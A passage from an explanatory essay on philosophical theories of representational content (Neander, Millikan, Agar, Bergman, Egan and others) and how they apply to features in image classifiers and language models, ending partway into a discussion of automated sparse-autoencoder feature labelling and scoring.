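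Neander's theory also implies that a healthy frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. She accepts this, because the frog's visual system is working as it should. A frog can still make mistakes if its thalamus is damaged, such as snapping at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Healthy people make mistakes much more often, which Neander explains by their reliance on learning and inference.

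#### Millikan and the consumer

Millikan's theory gives more weight to the *consumer*, the system that uses the state. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. These responses help if there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake respectively, so on this theory that is what the calls mean.

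In the frog, the consumer is the set of mechanisms that aim and shoot the tongue. On Millikan's theory, the state means whatever it had to correspond to in the past for these mechanisms to succeed, in the usual way, at what selection favoured them for. They were favoured for feeding the frog, which required food where the tongue landed. So the state means *food*, and the frog misrepresents a pellet as food whenever it snaps at one. The theory also rules out the light and the retinal image as contents, because neither feeds the frog.

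The answer *food* comes mainly from the requirement that the state's content explain past success. The appeal to a consumer isn't enough to settle the content because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we could describe the frog's motor system as aiming at food or at small dark moving things.

Besides food, a frog needs oxygen and gravity, but a defender of Millikan can exclude these because they are present whether or not the state occurs. The requirements that the fly carry no infection and that no crow be nearby are harder to exclude. Neander raises the same objection with male hoverflies, which chase females to mate. A chase contributed to the next generation only if the female was fertile and survived long enough to lay eggs, so on Millikan's theory a male that chased an infertile female would seem to have misrepresented her.

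Millikan answers that the producer also matters. The frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of reporting them. Martínez disputes this. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, credits Millikan with excluding the light and the retinal image but argues that several properties of the prey remain as candidates. The prey was nutritious, free of poison and small enough to swallow, and each of these facts helps explain why the catch succeeded.

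#### Agar and the combination

Nicholas Agar holds that the frog's state means *small dark moving food*, because this covers all the properties that contributed to selection. The state therefore misrepresents a pellet, because it isn't food, and a large pale moth, because it isn't small or dark.

Agar's proposal removes the need to choose, but Artiga objects that the content could keep growing. If being free of poison and being small enough to swallow also contributed, the content should include them too, and no biologist would describe a frog or a dragonfly as representing such a list. Martínez instead argues that the state means the natural kind that explains why the listed properties so often occur together, which in the simplified pond is *fly*.

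#### No single answer

Goode and Griffiths accept that the frog's signal has several contents and assign them to different sciences. A neuroanatomist can say that the frog detects dark specks, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a population geneticist that it detects whatever increases its fitness. Artiga objects that the content then depends on what the observer wants to explain, a dependence that teleological theories set out to avoid.

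Bergman also accepts that the frog's state has no single content, but treats this as a fact about the frog and compares it with vagueness. The word "bald" has a meaning even though there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. As evidence, he cites the disagreement among philosophers who know the same facts about frogs, even about which answer a good theory should give. This is some evidence for indeterminacy, though philosophers might also disagree because they want different things from a theory of content.

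### Predators and a red flag

In the frog's case, the speck and the food are the same object, so the theories look more alike than they are. A story Paul Pietroski published in 1992 makes the difference clearer. In it, a mutation gives some members of a colour-blind species, the kimu, a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation only because the climbers escape them.

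On Neander's theory, B means *red*, because the mechanism responds to red. On Millikan's theory, B means something like *fewer snorf this way*, because the climb saves the kimu only if that is true. Agar's rule would combine the two into *red, with fewer snorf this way*.

Suppose somebody plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Pietroski says the kimu would eagerly join the snorf. Their state is accurate on Neander's theory, though it gets them killed, and mistaken on the other two. Suppose instead that some fault causes B on a safe grey hilltop. The state is then accurate on Millikan's theory and mistaken on the other two.

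Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously represent red. They may never have met a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them. Millikan accepts the surprising result because what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could never think that there is food in some direction, since nothing looks nutritious as such. Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red.

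But a wish to see the sunrise seems reason enough for what the kimu do, and it also explains why they run towards the flag. Neander and Schulte add that scientists who study vision explain how animals first represent visible surfaces and only later the less visible properties that matter for survival. The kimu lack this later stage, so their case counts more heavily against Millikan's theory than the frog's does. The frog at least looks at the food that its state supposedly represents, while the kimu look at a sunrise.

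### Accidental and necessary coextension

Flies and small dark moving things coincide only by accident, and a moving pellet can be small and dark without being a fly. Fodor later argued that teleological theories also fail for pairs of properties where it is harder to find one without the other. His two examples differ enough to need separate answers.

The stock example of two properties that always occur together is having a heart and having a kidney, which Fodor assumes a law of nature keeps together. Suppose a predator finds its prey by the sound of heartbeats and can digest only kidneys. Its ears respond to hearts, so on Neander's theory the resulting state means *creature with a heart*. Its hunt succeeds only if the prey has a kidney, so on Millikan's theory the state means *creature with a kidney*. The theories differ, but each gives an answer because the two properties played different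 parts in the predator's success. Selection can favour a response because of one property and not the other, even when a law keeps the two together.

Fodor's other example uses closed plane figures. A *triangular* figure has three angles, and a *trilateral* one has three straight sides. Any figure that is one must also be the other. Selection therefore can't favor detecting one property over the other, because no animal could ever have gained from a triangular thing that wasn't trilateral.

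The encyclopedia's reply is that two properties with exactly the same causal powers are, on some plausible accounts, one property. On those accounts, a state that represents one also represents the other, so the theory leaves nothing out. People can still think of triangles in two ways, because one thought may contain the idea of an angle and the other the idea of a side. This answer suits thoughts with parts better than simple perceptual states, for which there may be no difference to explain.

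A unit in a network could detect triangles by their corners or by their edges, and the two versions would respond differently to a drawing with gaps at its corners. A figure with gaps isn't closed, so it is neither triangular nor trilateral. The unit's response would therefore be evidence of how it detects triangles, but not of whether it represents triangularity or trilaterality.

Most of the rival readings of a dog detector coincide only by accident. For example, a picture of a teapot is enough to separate "dog" from "neither cat nor bird". "Contains a dog" and "is not free of dogs" coincide necessarily, so no picture could separate them, but there is also no need to.

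### What each theory implies about the dog feature

To apply these theories to a network, we have to assume that training plays the same role as natural selection, which is open to dispute. One feature in the small network fires when at least two of the detectors for snouts, floppy ears and paws are active. We can suppose that later layers use its activation to output "dog".

On Neander's theory, the feature means *at least two of snout, floppy ears and paws*, the visible combination that activates it, because earlier layers respond to these shapes and not to the animal's species. On Millikan's theory, it means *dog*, because the later layers gave correct answers in training when a dog was present. On Agar's theory, it means *dog with at least two of these parts showing*.

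| Picture on which the feature fires | Neander | Millikan | Agar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | correct | correct | correct |
| Distant fox with snout and paws showing | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| Dog with only its tail showing, through a fault | mistaken | correct | mistaken |

Martínez's proposal would also favour *dog*, since being a dog explains why the three parts occur together. Bergman could say that the feature's content is indeterminate between the dog and the visible parts.

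Neander's second condition matters more here because every picture reaches the network as pixels. The feature means the snout, rather than the pattern of pixels, only if training favoured responding to the pixels as a means of responding to snouts. That is plausible for a network trained on photographs, but less so for one trained on computer-generated dogs, since those images were not made by photographing snouts.

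The complement reading depends on different parts of the network under each theory. Cats and birds affect this feature only through the three detectors, so under Neander's theory it has no content about their absence. If the feature instead stayed active until a cat or bird detector switched it off, her theory would support the reading *no visible sign of a cat or bird*, provided that an absence can be a cause.

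On Millikan's theory, what the feature means depends on how the later layers use it. When they output "dog", the presence of a dog explains why the output was right. The absence of cats and birds explains it only given the further fact that every training picture showed one of the three animals, so the feature means *dog*. But consider the system that sends the picture to a person for review whenever the feature fires. If this helped in training, the later layers do their job only if the picture has no cat or bird in it, so the same feature, with the same wiring before it, means *neither cat nor bird*. If a fault made it fire on a teapot, the firing would be correct on Millikan's theory and mistaken on Neander's.

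## Whether training gives a network's features one definite content

Theories of selected function rely on the ancestors of things like hearts and frogs. A network's dog feature has no ancestors, only a training run in which an algorithm adjusted its weights many thousands of times. If training gave the feature a function, it may also have settled whether the feature stands for dogs. Philosophers disagree about whether training can do this, and some doubt that a feature needs one definite content at all.

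### What gradient descent retains

Natural selection works on variants that already exist. Among animals with slightly different hearts, some survive and pass on their kind of heart. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, adjusts a single network instead of selecting among variants. It calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

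This difference doesn't rule out functions that come from training, because some theories let learning create functions too. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes one by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On Shea's theory, an outcome counts as a success if past outcomes of that kind helped stabilise the behaviour that produced them. Natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the system's own survival can each stabilise behaviour. Training is a kind of learning from feedback, so we need to know what it stabilises and because of which effect.

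Take a dog feature that is a neuron computing ReLU(*w · x − t*), where *x* lists the activations of the layer before and *t* is a threshold. The next layer multiplies the result by a weight *v* and adds it to a score, and the network gives "dog" the probability *p* = 1 / [1 + exp(−score)]. Let *y* be 1 if the annotators marked the picture as a dog and 0 if they didn't. When the neuron fires, the usual training rule changes its incoming weights by

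*Δw = η (y − p) v x*

where *η* is a small step size. When the neuron is silent, its weights stay the same.

If *v* is positive, a dog picture moves the weights towards *x*, so the neuron will respond more strongly to similar pictures. A cat picture that makes the neuron fire moves the weights away from *x*. Training therefore adjusts a single neuron according to whether its own firing helped or hurt. In this respect training is more precise than natural selection, which can favour a good eye only by favouring the whole animal that has it.

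But the rule measures only the effect of a small change while everything else stays the same. Suppose two neurons fire on a dog picture, and each adds 3 to a score that would otherwise be 0.

| Neurons left on | Probability of "dog" | Error, −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 99.8% | 0.002 |
| One | 95.3% | 0.049 |
| Neither | 50% | 0.693 |

With both neurons on, *y − p* is about 0.002, so neither gets much credit, and switching one off does little harm. Without either neuron, the network would perform at chance. Early in training, before either contributed anything, *y − p* was 0.5, about 200 times as large. On Shea's theory, a feature's function depends on that earlier period, so a researcher who tests only the finished network could miss that function.

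Assigning credit to a direction that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found is harder. A researcher can calculate how the error changes along that direction, but the same calculation works for a random direction, so the result doesn't show that training built the direction for anything. The SAE's separate training could give its features the function of rebuilding activations, but they could have a function that concerns dogs only if the original network already used the same direction.

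A researcher with copies of the network saved throughout training could reasonably say that a neuron responds to snouts because this reduced the error on pictures that annotators labeled "dog". This explains why the neuron is there, but the explanation is in terms of snouts and annotators, and it works just as well if the neuron doesn't stand for dogs.

### Dogs and what annotators call dogs

A frog's ancestors did well by snapping at specks because the specks were food, whereas a dog feature gained credit for firing because annotators had written "dog". Suppose the annotators labeled 1,000 pictures "dog", but 20 of them show wolves. The training rule contains the annotators' label, *y*, but no separate term for the animal, so the feature gets the same credit for firing on a wolf as on a dog. If a feature's content is whatever explains its past success, *what annotators call a dog* explains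 all 1,000 cases and *dog* explains only 980.

A defender of *dog* can correctly reply that, for the 980 pictures, dogs explain the credit by way of the annotators, who usually wrote "dog" because they saw one. But training depends on dogs only through the annotators' labels. If the annotators had marked the same pictures as cats, the neuron would have lost credit for firing, and it would have kept the credit if the pictures had shown lifelike toys that the annotators took for dogs.

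### Language models and the world

The same question arises on a larger scale for language models, many of which have learned only from text. A feature in such a model may fire whenever a passage is about dogs. It might stand for dogs, or for the word "dog" and the words that usually appear near it.

Williams retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that supports the second answer. An octopus taps an underwater telegraph cable between two English speakers, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually takes one speaker's place. Its replies may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the word "coconut" with one.

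#### The case for content about the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's internal states can be about the world if they meet two conditions. The states must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and training must have selected them because carrying that information helped the system persist or reproduce.

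The first condition seems easy to meet. People who write about dogs have usually seen some, so text about dogs carries information about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us learned about quarks and ancient cities in a similarly indirect way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds evidence from probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read facts about the world from a model's activations.

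For the second condition, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers fine-tune models partly to make them answer accurately. The internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because they carry information about how things are. On this argument, a dog feature that helps a model give correct answers about dogs has the function of carrying information about dogs.

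Their argument applies to image classifiers too. They hold that a model needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels, so getting its input from a camera isn't enough to make a dog-shape detector a dog detector.

#### The case against

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts that indirect causal links can be good enough, but questions whether training gives a model functions that involve the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, goes further, concluding that the features of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together) and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs.

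The point about beliefs is the annotator problem again, because training follows the raters' beliefs where these differ from the facts. Many people believe that dogs see only in black and white, although dogs can tell blue from yellow. If the raters who compare a chatbot's answers share this mistake, they will prefer the false answer, and training will make the chatbot more likely to give it. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes a similar objection, that a language model depends on its raters for its connection to the world, whereas theories of function gained their credibility from animals that had to find food and escape danger.

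Borrowing alone doesn't seem to be a problem, since people also learn much of what they know from teachers who are sometimes wrong. The objection about belief is harder to answer, because its rival content explains the same rewards and also the mistaken ones. The objection is weaker when the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, as when a program must pass an automatic test. But most claims about dogs have no automatic test, so *dog* and *what raters believe to be a dog* both remain possible.

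#### Prediction without raters

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough, especially in a domain with strict rules. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how researchers could read the state of each square from its activations. When they changed the activations to "flip" a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

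This is good evidence that the network uses something that matches the board. But an accurate transcript determines where every disc is, so "my disc is on this square" and "the moves so far would put my disc on this square" are true in exactly the same games. They could differ if the transcript had a copying error. If the network then followed the transcript and not the real board, it would be wrong if its feature meant the first and right if it meant the second. Its training would not settle which one the feature meant unless the training transcripts also contained such errors.

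Williams makes a related point with an example about Poland. Suppose the capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and most people still write "Warsaw". The output "Warsaw" is then a success if the model's task is to predict text, but a failure if its task is to give the capital. Williams holds that training on prediction alone sets the first task, because the error measure compares the model's output with the next word, whether or not the sentence is true. Fine-tuning on raters' preferences can set the second task.

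#### Content from outside the network

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also look to causes and history. They are externalists, who hold that what a system's states mean depends partly on things outside it. They think existing externalist theories rely too much on peculiarities of human beings, and propose removing these before applying the theories to AI.

They begin with Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. Programmers had trained SmartCredit to match the scores that human assessors gave to millions of earlier cases. This history makes it natural to think that the number is about creditworthiness, even if the network often gets it wrong. A classifier's output gets the meaning "dog" from its annotators in the same way.

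Lucie then points to the number 13,483, produced by a neuron in the middle of the network, and asks what it means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. An externalist who disagrees has to find a history specific to this neuron. The assessors' scores don't provide one directly, because nobody gave the neuron its own score.

### Content from structure

A feature might instead get its content from its place in a pattern. On a map, the distances between dots match the distances between towns, which helps make each dot stand for its town. Philosophers call such a match a *structural correspondence*, a pairing of internal states with outside things in which relations among the states mirror relations among the things. A rat's brain has cells that are each active in one place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other.

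Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues, who gave several language models the names of colours and compared the resulting activations with a standard map of how similar colours look to one another. The match was modest but statistically significant. It doesn't show that the models represent colours, because people may also use the words for similar colours in similar ways. The activations could reflect how the words are used, and match the colour map only as a result.

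Correspondences are too easy to find. Williams notes that distances in a frog's brain activity might, by chance, mirror distances among asteroids in a far-off galaxy. He therefore requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence. Later processing must respond to the internal relations, and the system must do better at its task because those relations match the external ones.

An experiment by Merullo and colleagues bears on the first requirement. They found a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it while the model was processing other countries. Adding the vector often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The model therefore seems to use a relation between activations, not only individual activations.

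For the second requirement, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words. The two differ because "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". If one adjustment improves the model's performance more, the structure it matches is the better candidate for what the model exploits. Chen and colleagues did part of this experiment. When they pushed activations for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, the models got worse at naming each city's country. But the researchers didn't try the rival adjustment, and they marked the answers as true or false although the models had only learned to predict text.

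This approach requires studying the dog feature together with others. The thylacine, an extinct marsupial, looked rather like a dog but was more closely related to kangaroos. If a classifier's activations for thylacines are closer to those for dogs than to those for kangaroos, the activations correspond to appearance rather than ancestry. If later layers also perform better because of that correspondence, a researcher could say that the dog feature marks a place in a map of appearances.

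The main difficulty is that one feature has little structure of its own. As with kernel alignment, reversing the feature so that it fires on everything except dogs changes none of the distances between pictures. Those distances therefore match the presence and the absence of a dog equally well. To choose between these two contents, we have to return to what later layers do when the feature fires.

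### The same weights with a different history

In Davidson's story, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into Swampman, a copy of Davidson. Swampman would walk to Davidson's house and seem to recognise his friends, but on a historical theory of content, Swampman has no thoughts about them.

The network version is a file of random numbers that happens to match the weights of a trained dog classifier. With a million weights of 16 bits each, the chance of a match is one in 2 to the power of 16 million, so this will never happen in practice. But it is easy to make two networks that have the same weights and different histories. Suppose one team trains on photographs of dogs, and another trains in the same way on computer-generated pictures that have the same pixels. The two teams get identical networks, as did the teams that chose different names for their first class.

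On a historical theory, the dog feature in the first network could stand for dogs while the one in the second stands only for a pattern in an image. No experiment on the networks could reveal this difference, because they would respond identically to every input. A researcher would have to consult the training records to know what either feature denotes. An ordinary copy of a network is less puzzling, since people copy a file because the original worked, much as animals inherit hearts because their ancestors' hearts worked.

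Many people find it hard to accept that identical networks could differ in content. Such a difference is useless for predicting what a network will do next, because it never affects the network's behaviour. Historical theories are more useful for identifying when a network has made a mistake. For example, one of two identical thermostats can be making a mistake while the other is not, if one owner wanted 18 degrees and the other wanted 20.

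The random file might acquire functions later. Shea counts both learning and contribution to a system's own survival as stabilising processes. If a company finds the file, uses it to caption pictures and keeps it because the captions are good, then naming dogs has helped to preserve it. Its dog feature might come to stand for dogs even though its weights never changed. However, it would be strange if this happened at one exact caption.

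### Whether there has to be one answer

#### Simple detectors

Daniel Dennett didn't think there was an exact moment to find. His example was a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then shipped to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. At first we would call this a mistake. If the new owners chose the machine because it accepts the local coin, we would come to call it correct, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett held that there is no fact about what the machine's state means beyond what it is there to do, and he treated the frog the same way.

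A researcher who follows Dennett can say that a dog feature stands for dogs in an app for pet owners. If someone installs the same network in a wildlife camera to count dogs, wolves and foxes together, the feature then stands for members of the dog family. If the network's use is consistent with two contents, the researcher can stop looking for the right one. But Dennett applied this reasoning to people as well, and it is hard to believe that our thoughts about dogs have no more definite content than a coin detector's states.

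David Papineau limits the conclusion to simple creatures. People act on beliefs and desires together, so we can ask what must be true for an action to satisfy the desire behind it. Someone who wants a dog and goes to a kennel succeeds only if a dog is there. A frog has no separate desires for flies, for food and for small dark things, so nothing singles out one of these as the content of its state. A feature in an image classifier seems closer to the frog. A researcher can therefore accept that the feature's content is indefinite and still hold that people think about dogs, but only if desires have definite contents, which also needs explaining.

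#### Several contents at once

In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) develops the idea that a state can have several contents, and he calls the full set its *indeterminacy profile*. The profile of the frog's state includes *speck* and *insect*, because both describe ways a present case can resemble the past cases that explain why frogs survived. A pellet is a speck but not an insect, so catching one resembles those cases in only one of these respects, and the state is partly correct.

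Bergman argues that content can still serve its usual purpose. Because *speck* is accurate more often and *insect* better explains the snap, giving both contents is more informative than giving either alone. He no longer relies on his earlier comparison with vague words such as "bald", because a profile, unlike a vague word, has a sharp boundary.

The dog feature's profile might contain *dog* and *at least two of snout, floppy ears and paws*. When the feature fires on a fox, a researcher could report that the response is correct about the visible parts and mistaken about the animal, without having to decide which content is the real one.

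Deciding what to include in the profile is difficult. The simplest version of the theory also includes the image on the frog's retina. Almost nobody accepts that the frog represents this image, and Bergman leaves open whether to allow it. Contrived contents are a further problem, because every training picture of a dog also fits "a dog in a picture from before 2100, or a teapot in a later one". Bergman would exclude such contents by distinguishing natural resemblances from artificial ones.

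That distinction doesn't help much with "neither cat nor bird", which is no more contrived than many everyday descriptions. The two readings classify a teapot differently, but if no teapot appeared in training, the feature never succeeded or failed on one there. Bergman discusses a similar problem from Manolo Martínez about a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. Several rules can fit all the past catches but classify this speck differently.

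#### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks researchers choose which content to assign. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she treats the internal states as real but their content as a *gloss*, a way of describing them that helps people understand the system. Like Goode and Griffiths, she would let scientists choose between *fly* and *small dark moving thing* according to their aims.

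The choice is limited because the state has to track what the gloss mentions. Scientists couldn't justify describing a brain state as representing share prices, for example, unless it tracked those prices. But Egan holds that a full account of the computation, together with facts about what its states correlate with, already explains how the system succeeds. The gloss connects this account to the ability scientists wanted to explain and helps them follow information through the system. It can also stand in for an explanation they haven't worked out yet, as when the vision scientist David Marr named a structure "EDGE" before anyone had described the processes that would use it.

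On this view, "the dog feature" is a good name in a study of how a classifier recognises dogs, and "the snout-and-paws feature" is a better one in a study of its earlier layers. The view also fits how researchers work, since they rarely consult a theory of content before naming a feature. Its main difficulty is that what counts as a mistake depends on the gloss. If one researcher glosses the feature as "dog" and another as "snout and paws", the same firing on a fox is an error for the first and correct for the second, though neither has discovered anything the other missed. That may be acceptable in a paper on vision, but a company that wants to know whether its dog alarm has failed needs to choose the gloss in advance.

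#### Meaning that belongs to the whole network

Lucie's bank gave the more radical answer that only the network as a whole means anything. Holists about meaning hold the less extreme view that each part has a meaning but gets it from its relations to the other parts. On this view, a researcher can't say what a dog feature denotes without describing how it relates to the features for wolves, fur and barking, and what the network does with all of them.

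SAEs seem to count against holism, because they break activations into parts that people can often describe one at a time. But a short description of when a feature fires doesn't show that the feature would mean the same thing in another network. The dog feature that leads to a caption and the dog feature that sends pictures for review could get the same description.

Holism has a familiar problem. Millière and Buckner note that if meaning depends on the whole network of relations, changing any part of it could alter every meaning in it. One more training step on pictures of boats would change what the dog feature denotes, and no two networks would share any contents. A holist can say that the contents remain similar, but then has to explain how similar they must be for both features to count as "dog".

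One can also doubt that every feature has a simple meaning without being a holist. There is good evidence that networks store some properties as directions, but it doesn't follow that a network consists entirely of such directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A network might use a direction to count the steps of an internal calculation, in which case no property of the input would be a good label for it. It might also follow a rule that no direction represents, just as a chess program can move knights correctly without storing a sentence about knights.

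A network may not represent "dog" as a simple property. It could have one feature for dogs, one for each breed, or several that together distinguish dogs from everything else. Which of these researchers find depends partly on how many features they look for. Suppose a network uses three features for animals and four for coat colours. A large enough SAE could learn 12 features instead of 7, including one for brown dogs and one for white dogs, even though the network has no single feature for either. A still larger SAE could learn a separate feature for every training picture.

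Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents don't match human concepts at all. A model's training differs so much from a human life that the model may track properties we have no words for. A feature that fires on all the dogs in a collection might then have a definite content that is neither *dog* nor any of the rival readings people have thought to test.

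## Labelling features from the inputs that activate them

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it. They run a collection of inputs, the *probing set*, through the network and record the feature's activation on each one. They select some of the inputs that activated it, and a person or a language model writes a *label*, a short description of what those inputs have in common. They then check how well the label predicts the feature's activations on new inputs. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give "mentions of dogs" as an example label.

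The procedure produces one label even where theories of content allow several. The feature's behaviour rules out some candidates, and the researchers rule out others by choosing which inputs to include, which activations to show the labeller, what sort of description to ask for and how to score it.

### From labelled pixels to language models

The procedure is older than SAEs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) reviews methods that go back to 2015, when Zhou and colleagues showed people the images that most activated a neuron and asked whether a description fitted them. In 2017, Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which uses images whose pixels people have already labelled. It compares the region where a neuron is strongly active with the region that carries a label such as "dog". The method can only give a neuron a label from that collection, so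 it could not label one "neither cat nor bird" unless someone had included that label.

Bills and colleagues gave both jobs to language models in 2023. One model reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a label. Another model reads the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each *token* (a word or part of a word). The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Bricken and colleagues soon used the same approach for SAE features.

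An SAE typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *DECODE*, whereas researchers who inspect features by hand often look at about a hundred. This makes automated labelling hard to avoid. But Kim, Lee and colleagues call it a self-referential loop, because language models both write and grade the labels, and nobody has a list of correct labels to compare them with.

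### Which inputs the labeller sees

The probing set determines which properties happen to occur together. A researcher who probed a dog feature only on photographs from dog shows could end up with the label "dogs on leads". Oikarinen and colleagues describe a similar case in the language model BERT. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some of its neurons seemed to have a clear meaning in one collection of text and a completely different one in another. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that looking only at the inputs with the highest activations contributed to this, along with the choice of text.

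Strong and weak activations of a feature can suggest different labels, even within one collection. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained an SAE with 6,144 features on a model that sorts news articles by topic. One feature was most active on words such as "weapons" and "bombs", mostly in passages about nuclear arms. At lower activations, it fired on "troops", "attack" and "threat" in reports of international conflict. Another feature was most active on mentions of the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations included mentions of space probes, but also "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space and "enterprise" in the name of a warship.

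Suppose the first feature fires on 1,000 passages. The 50 that activate it most strongly are about nuclear weapons, and the other 950 are about other conflicts. A labeller who saw only the ten strongest would probably write "nuclear weapons". Ten random passages would usually include at most one about nuclear weapons, so they support the label "international conflict".

Kerrigan and colleagues note that weak activations tend to be noisier and less important. That is a reason to give them less weight, but it doesn't show that they are mistakes. The feature might stand for nuclear weapons and sometimes misfire, or it might stand for armed conflict, with nuclear weapons as the clearest case. Later layers might also respond to the size of the activation, in which case a single label for every activation would omit differences that affect later computation. Showing the labeller only the strongest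 examples favours the nuclear weapons reading before anyone has tested it.

Current methods differ in how they sample:

- Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten random phrases that don't.
- Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, take up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations.
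- *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares explanations of image features that use only the images with the highest activations with explanations that also include the images with the lowest.

Inactive examples play the same role as the foils in Stanford and Kitcher's theory of naming. If all ten active phrases mention dogs and the inactive ones are about tax, football and cooking, the labeller can reject the label "English text" but not "animals". Rejecting "animals" requires an inactive phrase about another animal, such as a cat or a horse, and ten random phrases may well include none.

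The labeller also has to see enough of each input. Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool that shows the most active token with a few tokens on either side. Several of the five doctoral students who tried it asked to see the whole article, because the excerpt didn't always explain the activation. A user who copies an excerpt into the tool's test box may also get a different activation, since the feature can depend on text outside the excerpt.

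### What sort of description to ask for

Even with the same examples, different instructions can change the label. In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), each feature has a single activation for a whole 128-token passage. The paper tells the labelling model to describe a general pattern, such as topic, style or intent, in at most 30 words, and not to look for a token that triggers the feature. These instructions make sense for features that respond to whole passages, but they rule out "the word 'dog'" as a label.

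Suppose a feature fires on the word "dog", and the probing set contains that word only in articles about veterinary medicine. Under these instructions, its label might be "veterinary medicine". A labeller told to look for a trigger token might write "the word 'dog'". Both labels would describe the examples correctly.

Labellers can also miss either kind of pattern. Kim and colleagues use "missed syntax" for labels that leave out a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word, and "missed context" for labels that leave out a shared topic or tone. They mention a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". Someone looking for a common subject might label it "keeping in touch" and miss that all three words are misspelled.

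Different language models often write contradictory labels for the same feature. Kim and colleagues therefore display labels from three models and scores from three methods, and treat agreement as a sign that a label is reliable. They acknowledge that the labels may agree because the models share biases. For example, if all three models are biased towards short, positive descriptions, they will all write "dogs" rather than "neither cats nor birds", whichever reading is right.

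These methods use inputs as examples, so the labels describe what activates a feature, not what the feature does afterwards. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature whose activating inputs relate to cats but whose effects on the output relate to cuteness.

#### Labels without examples

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label new features without looking at the inputs that activate them. They train a language model to put into words the directions that features contribute to the SAE's reconstruction. To label a new feature, they add its direction to the model's internal activations, and the model describes it. They argue that this avoids superficial labels, which describe what the example inputs share rather than what the feature represents.

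The training undermines this argument, because the model learned from up to 48,000 labels on the website Neuronpedia, and those labels were based on the examples that activated each feature most strongly. If the people or models that wrote them tended to call snout features "dogs", the trained model will learn to do the same.

The evaluation has the same limitation. Another language model judged whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. For the largest model, with the most training labels, the labels agreed for 56% of 1,000 features whose existing labels had passed a strict quality filter. For the smallest model, reading from a late layer, they agreed for about 7% of a comparable set. Meng and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct. A model that correctly wrote "snouts" where Neuronpedia had "dogs" could lose credit.

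### Scoring a label

To score a label, researchers compare two lists. One gives the feature's activation on each input in the probing set, and the other gives whether, or how strongly, the label applies to each input. Oikarinen and colleagues show that almost all the scoring methods they reviewed, from 19 studies, fit this description. If *a* is the list of activations and *c* is the list for the label, then the score is

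*s = M(a, c)*

where *M* is some measure of how well the lists match. The methods differ in the measure, in the choice of probing set, and in whether they score whole inputs, tokens or pixels. They also differ in where *c* comes from, which may be existing annotations, people or a language model.

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of computation, so researchers now often use two simpler tests. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In *detection*, a language model is given the label and picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In *fuzzing*, it is given the label and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the feature. In both tests, the label affects the score only through the model's answers about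 particular inputs.

#### The pet neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with a neuron and six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so a good label for it would be "pet". Let *A* be the set of pictures on which the neuron fires and *C* the set to which a label applies. They compare three measures:

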